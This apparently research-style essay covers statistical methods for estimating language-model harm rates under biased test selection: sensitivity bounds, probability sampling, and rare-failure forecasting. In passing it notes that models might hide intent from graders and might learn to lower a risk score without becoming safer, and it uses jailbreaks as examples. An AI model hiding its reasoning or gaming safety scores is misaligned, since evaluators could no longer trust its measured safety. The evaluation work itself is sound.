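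If selection had no effect specific to a company, its models should do no better on these sentences relative to the others. Meta's models gained 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07. These are large changes, since the best model on the benchmark averaged only 0.36. Google's models gained 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01. Two newer Grok models from xAI had also scored too low, although the linguists never used them for screening. Developers who test a new model on its predecessor's failures will probably have the same problem.

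The check can't detect difficulty that all models share. Every remaining sentence had tricked at least two other models, so the whole set may be far harder than ordinary text even if no company gains an advantage. The check also requires several screening models. If a developer built a test entirely from one model's failures, removing the prompts that depended on that model would leave nothing to score.

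Another check uses negative-control outcomes, which the treatment can't affect but which share its suspected hidden causes. A difference in these outcomes between treatments therefore reveals bias. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Illusion of Intervention* to check experiments where language models simulate users. They gave identical simulated users different treatments, such as an assistant that praised a book and one that criticised it, then asked about fixed traits such as race and citizenship. The answers often differed between treatments, so the experiments were in effect comparing different people.

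Lin and colleagues tried to correct this by specifying more about each user. In the survey experiments, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the differences larger for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions about the topic itself usually reduced them. Choosing covariates in a graph is similar, because a plausible adjustment can also increase bias. The check can also miss problems. In the book experiment, race and citizenship barely changed for some models while the estimated treatment effect kept moving.

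An analyst could apply the idea to conversation length by counting repeated requests, which persistent users make often and which can be counted without grading for harm. Under the direct-effect graph, selection depends only on length, so repeated requests should be equally common in long conversations from the test and from deployment. Under the collider graph, persistent users have all of the long conversations in the test but only one in six in deployment, so repeated requests should be far more common in the long test conversations. A match would support adjusting for length, provided that repeated requests are a reliable sign of persistence.

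### Why results by subgroup have the same problem

An evaluator who publishes a failure rate for each subgroup and leaves out the overall average still has to choose a causal graph. Splitting the results by length holds length fixed, which opens the same path as adjusting for it. Readers will take "1% of long conversations" as a statement about the product, but under the collider graph the deployment figure for long conversations is 0.21%, so the subgroup result is almost five times too high.

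Comparisons between subgroups can be wrong as well. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of requests in both English and Hindi. The test includes 1% of harmless responses in each language, but 50% of harmful responses in English and only 10% in Hindi, because English-speaking users report more of them. The rate of harmful responses in the test is 33.6% for English and 9.2% for Hindi, so the model looks nearly four times worse in English.

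In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for models that predict outcomes such as illness. They find that when selection has distorted the data, neither subgroup results nor statistical tests of independence are reliable without explicit assumptions about how selection worked. If selection depends on both the outcome and the subgroup, even a model that predicts perfectly well within the selected data can be miscalibrated in the population, and by different amounts for different subgroups.

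Subgroup rates can also differ in representative data, because the subgroups contain different mixes of easy and hard cases. Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each subgroup with the whole population after reweighting the population to match the subgroup on a chosen variable. Analysts have to choose that variable based on what they know about the causal structure.

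## Bounding the harm rate when selection has unmeasured causes

When hidden difficulty directly affects selection (S), the analyst can still calculate how far the true harm rate could be from the corrected one by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden selection. This gives a range for the true harm rate. The width of the range depends on the assumed limit, which the analyst has to justify.

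### A limit on the selection ratio

Take all deployment inputs of one request type z, and let Y record whether the model would fail on each, even if evaluators never ran it. Let s₁ be the chance that an input on which the model would fail enters the test, and s₀ the chance for an input that it would handle well. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1 | z, S=1) = s₁ P(Y=1 | z) / P(S=1 | z)

P(Y=0 | z, S=1) = s₀ P(Y=0 | z) / P(S=1 | z).

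Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(S=1 | z) and leaves the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing:

true odds = test odds / r, where r = s₁/s₀.

If r is 2, failing inputs were twice as likely as others to enter the test, so the odds of failure in the test are twice the odds in traffic. The test results contain no information about r, because nobody ran the model on the inputs that were left out. The same formula applies when people write prompts by hand instead of drawing them from traffic, with r measuring how over-represented failing prompts are relative to the rest.

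The analyst now assumes that r lies between 1/G and G for some number G. A type with a test failure rate of p then has a true rate between p/(p + G(1 − p)) and Gp/(Gp + 1 − p). For the running example with G = 3:

| Request type | Lowest rate | Test rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.033% | 0.1% | 0.299% |
| Borderline | 0.68% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Overtly adversarial | 7.7% | 20% | 42.9% |
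| All deployment inputs | 0.060% | 0.175% | 0.501% |

The deployment harm rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.50%. Most of the uncertainty comes from everyday requests. Even if the model failed on every adversarial prompt, the harm rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, so the analyst should examine most closely how evaluators chose the everyday prompts.

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) uses a similar limit to train prediction rules that are robust to biased sampling. Its parameter Γ limits how far an input's chance of selection, given its covariates and outcome, can differ from the chance given its covariates alone. For rare failures, the two limits are almost the same assumption. With Γ = 3, the bounds on the harm rate in the running example are 0.058% and 0.525%, which are the corrected rate divided by three and multiplied by three.

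Sahoo and colleagues let recorded covariates affect selection by any amount and limit only the part of selection that the covariates don't explain. A limit Γ on all selection would be useless here. Adversarial prompts are 500 times as common in the test as in deployment, so Γ would have to be at least 500 even without hidden causes.

### The value of G that changes the decision

An analyst who can't settle on one value of G can calculate the range for several.

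| G | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175% | 0.175% |
| 2 | 0.089% | 0.341% |
| 3 | 0.060% | 0.501% |
| 5 | 0.036% | 0.807% |
| 10 | 0.018% | 1.524% |

Suppose a company will release the model only if its harm rate is below 0.3%. The estimate of 0.175% is below this limit, but the upper end of the range reaches it when G is about 1.75, the tipping point. If failing prompts could have been underrepresented by a factor of 1.75, the test doesn't support release. With a limit of 1%, the tipping point would be about 6.3.

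Epidemiologists use the same method. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) derives summary measures of how strong selection would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives an example from a study of sudden infant death, where the odds ratio for mothers' reported antibiotic use was 1.42 among the selected cases and controls. Researchers can divide that figure and its confidence limits by an assumed selection factor, and a factor of 1.42 would remove the association.

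A comparison between two models has its own tipping point. The successor model described earlier had a corrected rate of 0.359%, about twice its predecessor's 0.175%. If selection could distort the two results in opposite directions, their ranges would meet at a G of only 1.44. If r is the same for both models within each request type, the successor remains worse throughout the range for G = 3. An equal r is plausible when people chose the prompts without running either model, but not when they chose prompts that the predecessor had failed.

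### Evidence for a plausible G

The best evidence is a record of how the builders chose the prompts. If every input of a given type had a chance between a and b of entering the test, then s₁ and s₀ also lie between a and b, because they are averages of those chances, so G can't exceed b/a. Suppose a team sampled 1% of everyday conversations but let reviewers double the chance for conversations that looked interesting and halve it for dull ones. The chances would range from 0.5% to 2%, so G = 4 would be enough regardless of the reviewers' reasons.

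If reviewers could discard any prompts they liked, no finite G follows. Suppose they kept 4,000 of 5,000 everyday candidates, and the model failed on four of those. Its failure rate on all 5,000 would be 0.08% if it would have passed every discarded prompt, and 20.08% if it would have failed them all. When a failure is rare, a high retention rate limits how much the rate measured on the test can overstate the rate among all candidates, but places almost no limit on how much it can understate it.

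An analyst can judge a value of G by comparing it with the effect of a recorded covariate. In the example where long conversations directly raised the failure rate, ignoring length made the everyday rate look like 0.1% when it was 0.337%, which corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1/3.4. An analyst who adjusts for length and then sets G = 3 is assuming that the unrecorded causes matter slightly less than length did. That assumption can be wrong. In the first version of the running example, where the true everyday rate was 0.5%, the ratio was about 1/5 and the true harm rate of 0.563% fell outside the range for G = 3.

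Selection on earlier failures can require a far larger G. From the pool of 100,000 prompts, a builder kept only the 399 that an earlier model had failed. The new model failed on 22.6% of this test and 0.4% of the pool, so r was about 73. If the builder had also kept a random tenth of the other prompts, r would have been about 2.95. Someone who downloaded this larger test without the labels for earlier failures could reasonably defend a G of 3 if they knew how strongly the two models' failures overlapped, but would need a G of 10 if they knew only the sampling fraction.

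Knowing the direction of selection also narrows the bounds. With G = 73 and no view about direction, the 399 prompts would imply a failure rate between 0.4% and 95.5%. If the analyst is confident that the models tend to fail on the same prompts, r is at least 1 and the upper bound falls to 22.6%. In the infant death study, a similar argument needs no numerical parameter. If antibiotic use and infant death each made selection more likely, and their joint effect on selection was no stronger than their separate effects imply, the true odds ratio was at least 1.42.

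### Sampling error and grading error

The range of 0.06% to 0.50% assumes the test failure rates are exact, so it isn't a confidence interval. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, makes the same distinction for a retrieval system's accuracy. The study removed leaked information in two ways that were biased in opposite directions, and it describes the resulting range of 5.2% to 24.4% as "a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval". It also reports the point at which each conclusion fails.

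An analyst can show both kinds of uncertainty by applying G to the ends of the confidence interval. The four everyday failures gave a 95% interval of 0.027% to 0.256% for the everyday rate. With G = 3, and the test rates for the other two types held at their estimates, the harm rate could be between 0.036% and 0.95%. A larger test built in the same way would narrow this range towards 0.06% to 0.50%, but no further.

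Keeping the steps separate also prevents a mistake when a test has no everyday failures. The estimated odds are then zero, and multiplying them by any G still gives zero, so the analyst should start from the upper confidence limit instead. For 4,000 independent prompts without a failure, that limit is 0.075%, which becomes 0.22% with G = 3.

The bounds need a third allowance, for the grader's errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that language models' reports of a hidden label alone don't limit how common the label could be, unless the researcher makes assumptions that restrict the models' errors. Asking more models doesn't remove the problem, since their errors can be related.

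### A limit in percentage points

Zeng, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Generalization and Transportation*, limit the difference in average outcomes instead of the selection ratio. They consider how to apply a study's results to another population, such as applying findings about diet in pregnancy to all pregnant women in the United States. They assume that, among people with the same covariates, the average outcome under a given treatment differs by at most δ between the study and the target population. If the treatment was randomized and the target population is separate from the study, the target average lies within δ of the adjusted estimate.

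The difference between two treatments can be off by up to 2δ, because each average can be off by up to δ, in opposite directions. The smallest δ that could reverse the comparison is therefore half the estimated difference. For the two models in the running example, it is half of 0.184, or 0.092 percentage points.

Even a small δ can be large relative to the rate of a rare harm. One percentage point would be a modest allowance in a trial where 20% of patients have the outcome. In the running example, it allows the everyday failure rate to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the harm rate to reach 1.175%, nearly seven times the estimate. Because no rate can fall below zero, the lower bound on the harm rate is 0.048%. To keep the upper bound below the 0.3% release limit, δ would have to be less than 0.125 percentage points.

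Using a single δ means assuming that an error of one point is equally plausible for everyday and adversarial prompts, whereas a single G allows the everyday rate to rise by 0.2 points and the adversarial rate by 23. G suits rare failures better, and the records of how people built the test are direct evidence about its value. However, δ covers any reason for a difference between test and deployment, including a test format that changes the model's behaviour, while a G justified by who selected which prompts covers only selection.

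A ratio of averages falls between the two. *The effect of COVID-19 vaccinations on self-reported depression and anxiety* (2021) lets average outcomes differ by a factor between 1 − τ and 1/(1 − τ), and extends this to non-random samples. Setting τ to two-thirds allows a factor of three in either direction, which is nearly the same as G = 3 when failures are rare.

### An upper bound for medical prediction models

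Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that parameters such as G are chosen ad hoc and can make bounds too loose. Their method has no such parameter. It bounds the average error that a model trained on selected patients would have in a wider population, and it needs three kinds of information:

- A selected dataset that records the outcome, the model's inputs and every variable that caused selection.
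- The joint distribution in the target population of at least some of those selection variables, such as age and income.
- The mean and variance in the target population of all the other variables.

The method first weights patients by the selection variables whose target distribution is known. For each patient, it then finds the value of the remaining selection variables that would make that combination of inputs and outcome most common, and weights the patient as though the whole target population had that value. The resulting bound can't understate the error if the recorded variables explain selection completely and the overlap requirement holds.

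In the running example, suppose length affected selection of everyday prompts, and the analyst doesn't know the distribution of lengths in deployment. The failure rate was 0.053% for short conversations and 1% for long ones, so the analyst computes the bound by treating every everyday conversation as long. The resulting harm rate is at most 1.05%. When length was the only missing cause of selection, the true rate was 0.405%, so the bound is valid but more than twice the true rate.

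Researchers may not know which recorded variables caused selection. Liu and colleagues use a heuristic to identify them. They search for weights that make the selected data match the target population's known means or variances, then count a variable as a cause of selection if its coefficient in the weighting model is clearly different from zero. On a 0-to-1 measure that emphasises finding all the true causes, the heuristic scored 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on data from All of Us, an American health research programme.

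The main test simulated the selection of a biased subset from a target population of 255,612 All of Us participants. Across 30 prediction tasks, the bound was at or above the true error 97% of the time, allowing a small tolerance, compared with 82% for the best of the standard weighting methods. On synthetic data, the figures were 90% and 50%. This comparison favors the bound because the other methods estimate the error itself, and a good estimate will often fall below the true value.

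The bound was also further from the truth on average than the standard methods. It exceeded the true log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, by 0.06 on average and by 0.17 at the 95th percentile, while the standard methods were too low by about 0.01. The bound is therefore a useful warning against overconfidence but a poor estimate. With small samples or strong selection, it could also be too low.

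Liu and colleagues then tested the bound under real selection. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from more than 200,000 patients at one American hospital, and used All of Us as the target. The bound came close to the true error for hypertension and type 2 diabetes. For deaths in hospital, they had no true error to compare it with. The two successes are encouraging but don't show how often the bound would hold under real selection.

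Liu and colleagues worked mainly with a few categorical variables, for which they could estimate probabilities by counting, and left language models to future work. To use the method on language-model prompts, a developer would need to replace the text of each prompt with a short list of labels, and label a sample of traffic to get the labels' averages. The worst-case step would also need to account for sampling error, because with four everyday failures, a group may have the highest failure rate only by chance.

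The builders must also have recorded every cause of selection, which is a harder problem. An earlier model's failure on a prompt qualifies as a recorded cause if the developer kept the labels, and that model's failure rate in production would supply the average for this variable. But a test made up only of earlier failures violates the overlap requirement. A tester's hunch that a prompt looks tricky doesn't qualify, so the analyst still needs something like G to account for it.

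### The worst case over every model that fits the graph

Partial transportability extends worst-case reasoning to any causal graph. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) consider every causal model that has the assumed graph and reproduces the available data, and find the highest error that any of these models allows in the target setting. They prove that this maximum is a tight upper bound when the variables are discrete, so lowering it requires more data or assumptions.

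To search over hidden causes of any form, the analyst can classify cases by how they would respond. Suppose Y depends on whether a request uses a jailbreak. However complicated the hidden causes are, each request must follow one of four rules: the model always fails, never fails, fails only with the jailbreak, or fails only without it. The analyst then needs to consider only eight probabilities, which describe how common each rule is among requests with and without jailbreaks. Finding the worst case is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

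Suppose half of the test requests on a sensitive topic use a jailbreak, compared with 10% in deployment. The model fails on 20% of the test requests with a jailbreak and 2% of those without. If no unmeasured factor affects both jailbreak use and whether the model fails, reweighting gives an estimated deployment failure rate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

Suppose people are more likely to try a jailbreak on some kinds of request than others, for unrecorded reasons that also affect whether the model fails. The four rules are equally common in the test and in deployment, but users may apply jailbreaks to different requests than testers did. The deployment failure rate for this topic could then be anywhere from 0% to 61%. The range is this wide mostly because it allows for requests on which the model fails only without a jailbreak. If the analyst rules those out, the range narrows to 1% to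 21%.

The developer can narrow the range further by running every test request with and without a jailbreak. If the model fails on 20% of requests with a jailbreak and 2% without, then 2% always fail and 18% fail only with a jailbreak. The harm rate is therefore at least 2%, and it reaches its maximum of 12% if users apply all their jailbreaks to that 18%.

For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to search for the worst case. In one experiment, classifiers decided whether a handwritten digit was at least five, and colour matched the correct answer in 80% to 90% of the training images. The causal graph allowed the link between colour and digit to change. A conventionally trained classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, because the link could reverse. The worst-case error was 25% for one given only greyscale images. The researchers acknowledge that the method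 needs a causal graph, which is hard to specify for text or images.

Data from several sources can tighten the bounds. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) computes bounds from each source and keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If no source narrows the range, it returns the full range of possible values. Park and Lee likewise count a result as partially transportable only if the bounds exclude some values that were possible from the start.

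### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A range from 0.06% to 0.50% may seem unhelpful to a company deciding on a release, and a range from 0% to 61% is useless. A developer under pressure may prefer to report the single corrected figure, or may pick a small G after seeing the results. Publishing the tipping point makes it easier to resist picking a small G, because readers can judge whether a ratio of 1.75 is plausible without accepting the developer's choice of G.

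The 0.175% figure assumes G = 1, so reporting it alone doesn't remove the uncertainty. A wide range can still be enough for a release decision, which usually depends on only one end of it. The model in the running example passes a limit of 1% for any G up to 6.3. If the limit is 0.05%, the lower end of the range at G = 3 is above it, so the company can reject the model even though it doesn't know the harm rate to within a factor of eight.

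If the range straddles the limit, the company needs other data. Bounds are most useful when such data are scarce. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared a predictor trained on a small target sample with one that was also constrained by bounds from partial transportability. The bounds reduced the error when the sample was small, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew. Bounds on harm rates would lose their advantage in the same way. If a developer graded 2,000 random deployment inputs and found four failures, the 95% interval would be about 0.05% to 0.51%. This is nearly the same as the range for G = 3, and it would require no assumption about how the test's authors chose their prompts.

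## Sampling test inputs with known probabilities

Grading random deployment inputs requires no assumption about selection, because the evaluator controls the selection. In probability sampling, each input in a defined body of traffic has a known, nonzero chance of entering the test. The simplest form gives every input the same chance. An evaluator may also draw risky inputs more often than ordinary ones, as long as they set the probabilities themselves and record them.

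### Weighting by the chance of being drawn

Suppose a product received N inputs in October, and a classifier has labelled each one by request type. The evaluator gives input i a probability πᵢ based on its label, and a random number decides whether it enters the sample. The evaluator then runs the unreleased model on the drawn inputs, grades every response and computes

(1/N) Σ_{i in sample} yᵢ / πᵢ,

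where yᵢ is the harm indicator for input i. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A failure on an input that had a 1-in-500 chance of being drawn counts as 500 failures in the traffic.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, let Sᵢ equal 1 if the evaluator draws input i and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then (1/N) Σ Sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, summed over all N inputs. Only Sᵢ is random, and its average over repeated draws is πᵢ, which cancels the πᵢ in the denominator. The expected estimate is therefore (1/N) Σ yᵢ, the harm rate for October's traffic.

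This proof doesn't depend on why the model fails on some inputs. On the graph, the only arrows into S come from the recorded label and the random number, and no path connects the random number to Y. Hidden difficulty can affect S only through the label, so the evaluator doesn't need to draw a causal graph of selection or estimate weights. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate either. If it labelled half of the adversarial requests as everyday, the estimate would still be unbiased, because πᵢ depends on the label the classifier gave.

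### Dividing the test among request types

Unequal probabilities can make the estimate more precise. For a fixed number of inputs, the standard error is smallest when the number drawn from each request type is proportional to

P\*(z) × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the type's failure rate. In the running example this comes to 0.0307 for everyday requests, 0.0041 for borderline ones and 0.0004 for adversarial ones, or about 87%, 12% and 1% of the sample.

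| Design, 20,000 inputs | Everyday | Borderline | Adversarial | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 0.049 |
| Simple random sample | 19,400 | 580 | 20 | 0.030 |
| Most precise split | 17,460 | 2,312 | 228 | 0.025 |

If October's traffic had 10 million inputs, the most precise split would draw about 1 in 556 everyday requests, 1 in 125 borderline ones and 1 in 44 adversarial ones. A simple random sample would need about 28,300 inputs to be equally precise.

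The evaluator has to guess the failure rates in advance, perhaps from the previous model, but a bad guess increases the standard error only slightly. An evaluator who expected an everyday failure rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1% would draw only 13,700 everyday requests, and the standard error would rise from 0.025 to 0.027 points. The classifier that mislabelled half of the adversarial requests would raise the standard error to about 0.026 points.

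The best split for estimating the overall failure rate includes too few adversarial requests to study them well. With only 228, the standard error of their 20% failure rate is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the original test. A developer who needs both rates can sample more adversarial requests, and the estimate of the overall rate will still be unbiased because the sampling probabilities are known.

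### Assumptions that remain

Known probabilities let the evaluator correct for the arrows into S, but the difference nodes stay in the graph. The sample represents only the traffic that the evaluator could draw from, which survey statisticians call the frame. Users who don't share their data have a probability of zero, so no weighting can correct for their absence. If they sent a fifth of all inputs and the model failed on theirs twice as often as on the rest, the true failure rate would be 0.21% when the sample estimate was 0.175%.

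The grader's errors also carry over into the estimate. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Graders must grade every drawn response, since skipping some would let properties of the response affect S again.

A model may respond differently in the test environment than in the product, and this difference caused the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts. Traffic also changes over time. Users may send a model with new abilities requests that nobody sent to its predecessor, and no method of sampling old traffic will include them.

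### The case for probability sampling in AI evaluation

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend probability samples as the basis for AI evaluation, because evaluators can't check an unknown selection process, or a correction for it, from the graded responses alone. They demonstrated the problem on PRISM, using its 68,371 chatbot responses, each rated by the user who received it, as the whole population. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other responses, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The average rating was biased, and larger samples didn't reduce the bias. The 95% intervals covered the true value far less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell as the samples grew.

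Prediction-powered inference corrects an automated judge's results by the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample. If that sample over-represents bad responses, the estimate of the average error is wrong, so adding automated labels doesn't solve the problem of non-random selection.

Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and harmful ones are twice as likely to reach a human reviewer. Then 1.98% of the reviewers' sample will be harmful. A judge that flags 60% of harmful responses and 0.5% of acceptable ones will flag 1.10% of all traffic and 1.68% of the reviewers' sample. The correction adds the difference between 1.98% and 1.68% to the judge's 1.10%, which gives an estimate of 1.40%. This removes about 60% of the bias, and only a perfect judge would allow the correction to remove all of it. If the selection probabilities are known, the evaluator can remove the bias regardless of the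 judge's accuracy by dividing each labelled error by its selection probability πᵢ.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 task types from random samples of 932 benchmark questions. They tried three predictors of whether phi-4 would answer a question correctly. The table gives the typical error for a task type, in percentage points.

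| Method | Answers of an older mathematics model | Answers of a small general model | Share of earlier models that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled grades alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned to the predictor's quality | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned, then smoothed across task types | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With the two weak predictors, prediction-powered inference did worse than ignoring the predictor. Tuning prevents this by shrinking the correction when the predictor is poor. Smoothing pulls each estimate towards those for similar task types, which adds some bias but reduces random error. Intervals from all the methods contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

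Kawano and colleagues cite research in which no method of choosing benchmark questions consistently beat a random subset once the model being tested was more accurate than the models used to choose the questions. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by benchmark designers, that carefully chosen questions are more efficient than random ones. Kawano and colleagues' own experiments concern accuracy and user satisfaction, so they support the argument about selection bias but don't show how well smoothing works for rare harms.

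### Harms too rare for a random sample

OpenAI says that deployment simulation can measure behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that for an audit to discover it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 messages. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000 messages.

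One proposal for rarer failures is to sample risky inputs more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a model would fail on 100 of a billion messages, and a classifier flags a million messages that include 90 of those failures. A simple random sample of a million messages would probably contain no failures. If the evaluator instead draws 500,000 flagged messages and 500,000 others, they should expect 45 failures among the flagged ones. Each of these counts twice because the evaluator drew half the flagged messages, which gives the correct total of 90 failures among flagged messages.

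The sample would almost certainly miss the ten failures that the classifier didn't flag. Finding no failures in 500,000 unflagged messages shows only that their failure rate is below about 1 in 167,000, so the rest of the traffic could still contain nearly 6,000 failures. Oversampling therefore measures mainly the dangers that the classifier can recognise.

Some failures are rare because the model's response to a given prompt varies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. To estimate these probabilities more efficiently, the researchers altered the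 model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

Estimating the chance of drawing a rare dangerous prompt is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest events, so they returned an estimate of zero.

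In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They multiply the chance that a response is at least mildly bad by the chance that such a response is worse still, and so on, so six stages of 10% each give a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce extremely long responses. However, their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

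### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts on which a model comes close to failing. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that when ψ is high, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the number of prompts in deployment.

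On this line, log p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Log p has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. This forecast covers only the worst prompt, so it is not an estimate of the deployment harm rate, which is an average over all prompts.

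In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

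Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. It did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A test set of deliberately difficult prompts violates this assumption. A random sample of traffic satisfies it until users change what they ask. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

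Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

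They prove that the error has several parts. One is random noise from the small number of high scores. Another arises when the tail isn't straight on the chosen scale, and can make the forecast too high or too low. A third makes the forecast too low when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, since a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 inputs will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time, so users can't assume the method errs in a particular direction. There is good reason to investigate when the forecast is high, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

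Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### What a clean result can show

Evaluators often report that a model produced no harmful responses. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Let p be a harm rate that would count as unsafe, and rp a lower rate that would be acceptable. After n independent prompts without a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

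[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the evaluator needs approximately

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts. The required number is inversely proportional to the harm rate.

If a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts (the number in AdvBench), the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test 59.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass 77% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that a model has the higher rate rather than the lower one by only 0.77. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates, with the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe one.

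| Unsafe rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts for a chance below 5% | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a test could feasibly include. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on all of them would not halve the odds. This limit depends on the budget. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 messages after GPT-5.4's release. A test of that size would lower the limit to about 1 in 500,000, which is still far above the rate that a developer might tolerate for a catastrophic failure.

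The bound applies to the distribution from which the evaluator randomly drew the prompts, such as deployment traffic. In the running example, where the release limit is 0.3%, about 1,000 random inputs without a failure would put the upper bound at the limit. A model with a harm rate of 0.175% would produce no failures in a sample of that size only 17% of the time, so the company should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

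Reports must also state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate only the rate per prompt, not the rate per response.

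### Why adversarial tests are still necessary

A sample of traffic shows how often harm occurs under current use, while adversarial testers look for what someone could make the model do if they tried. They need only one reproducible harmful response to show that the model can produce it. Clean responses to ordinary requests, even a thousand of them, provide almost no evidence about what a determined attacker could obtain.

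A dangerous capability can have almost no effect on the present harm rate. Suppose a jailbreak always works but appears in only one message in 100 million. It adds 0.000001 percentage points to the harm rate, and no feasible random sample would reveal it. If someone publishes it and it spreads to 0.1% of traffic, it adds 0.1 points, more than half of the running example's 0.175%. If the failure is severe enough that a single case matters, the developer needs to know about the jailbreak before it spreads.

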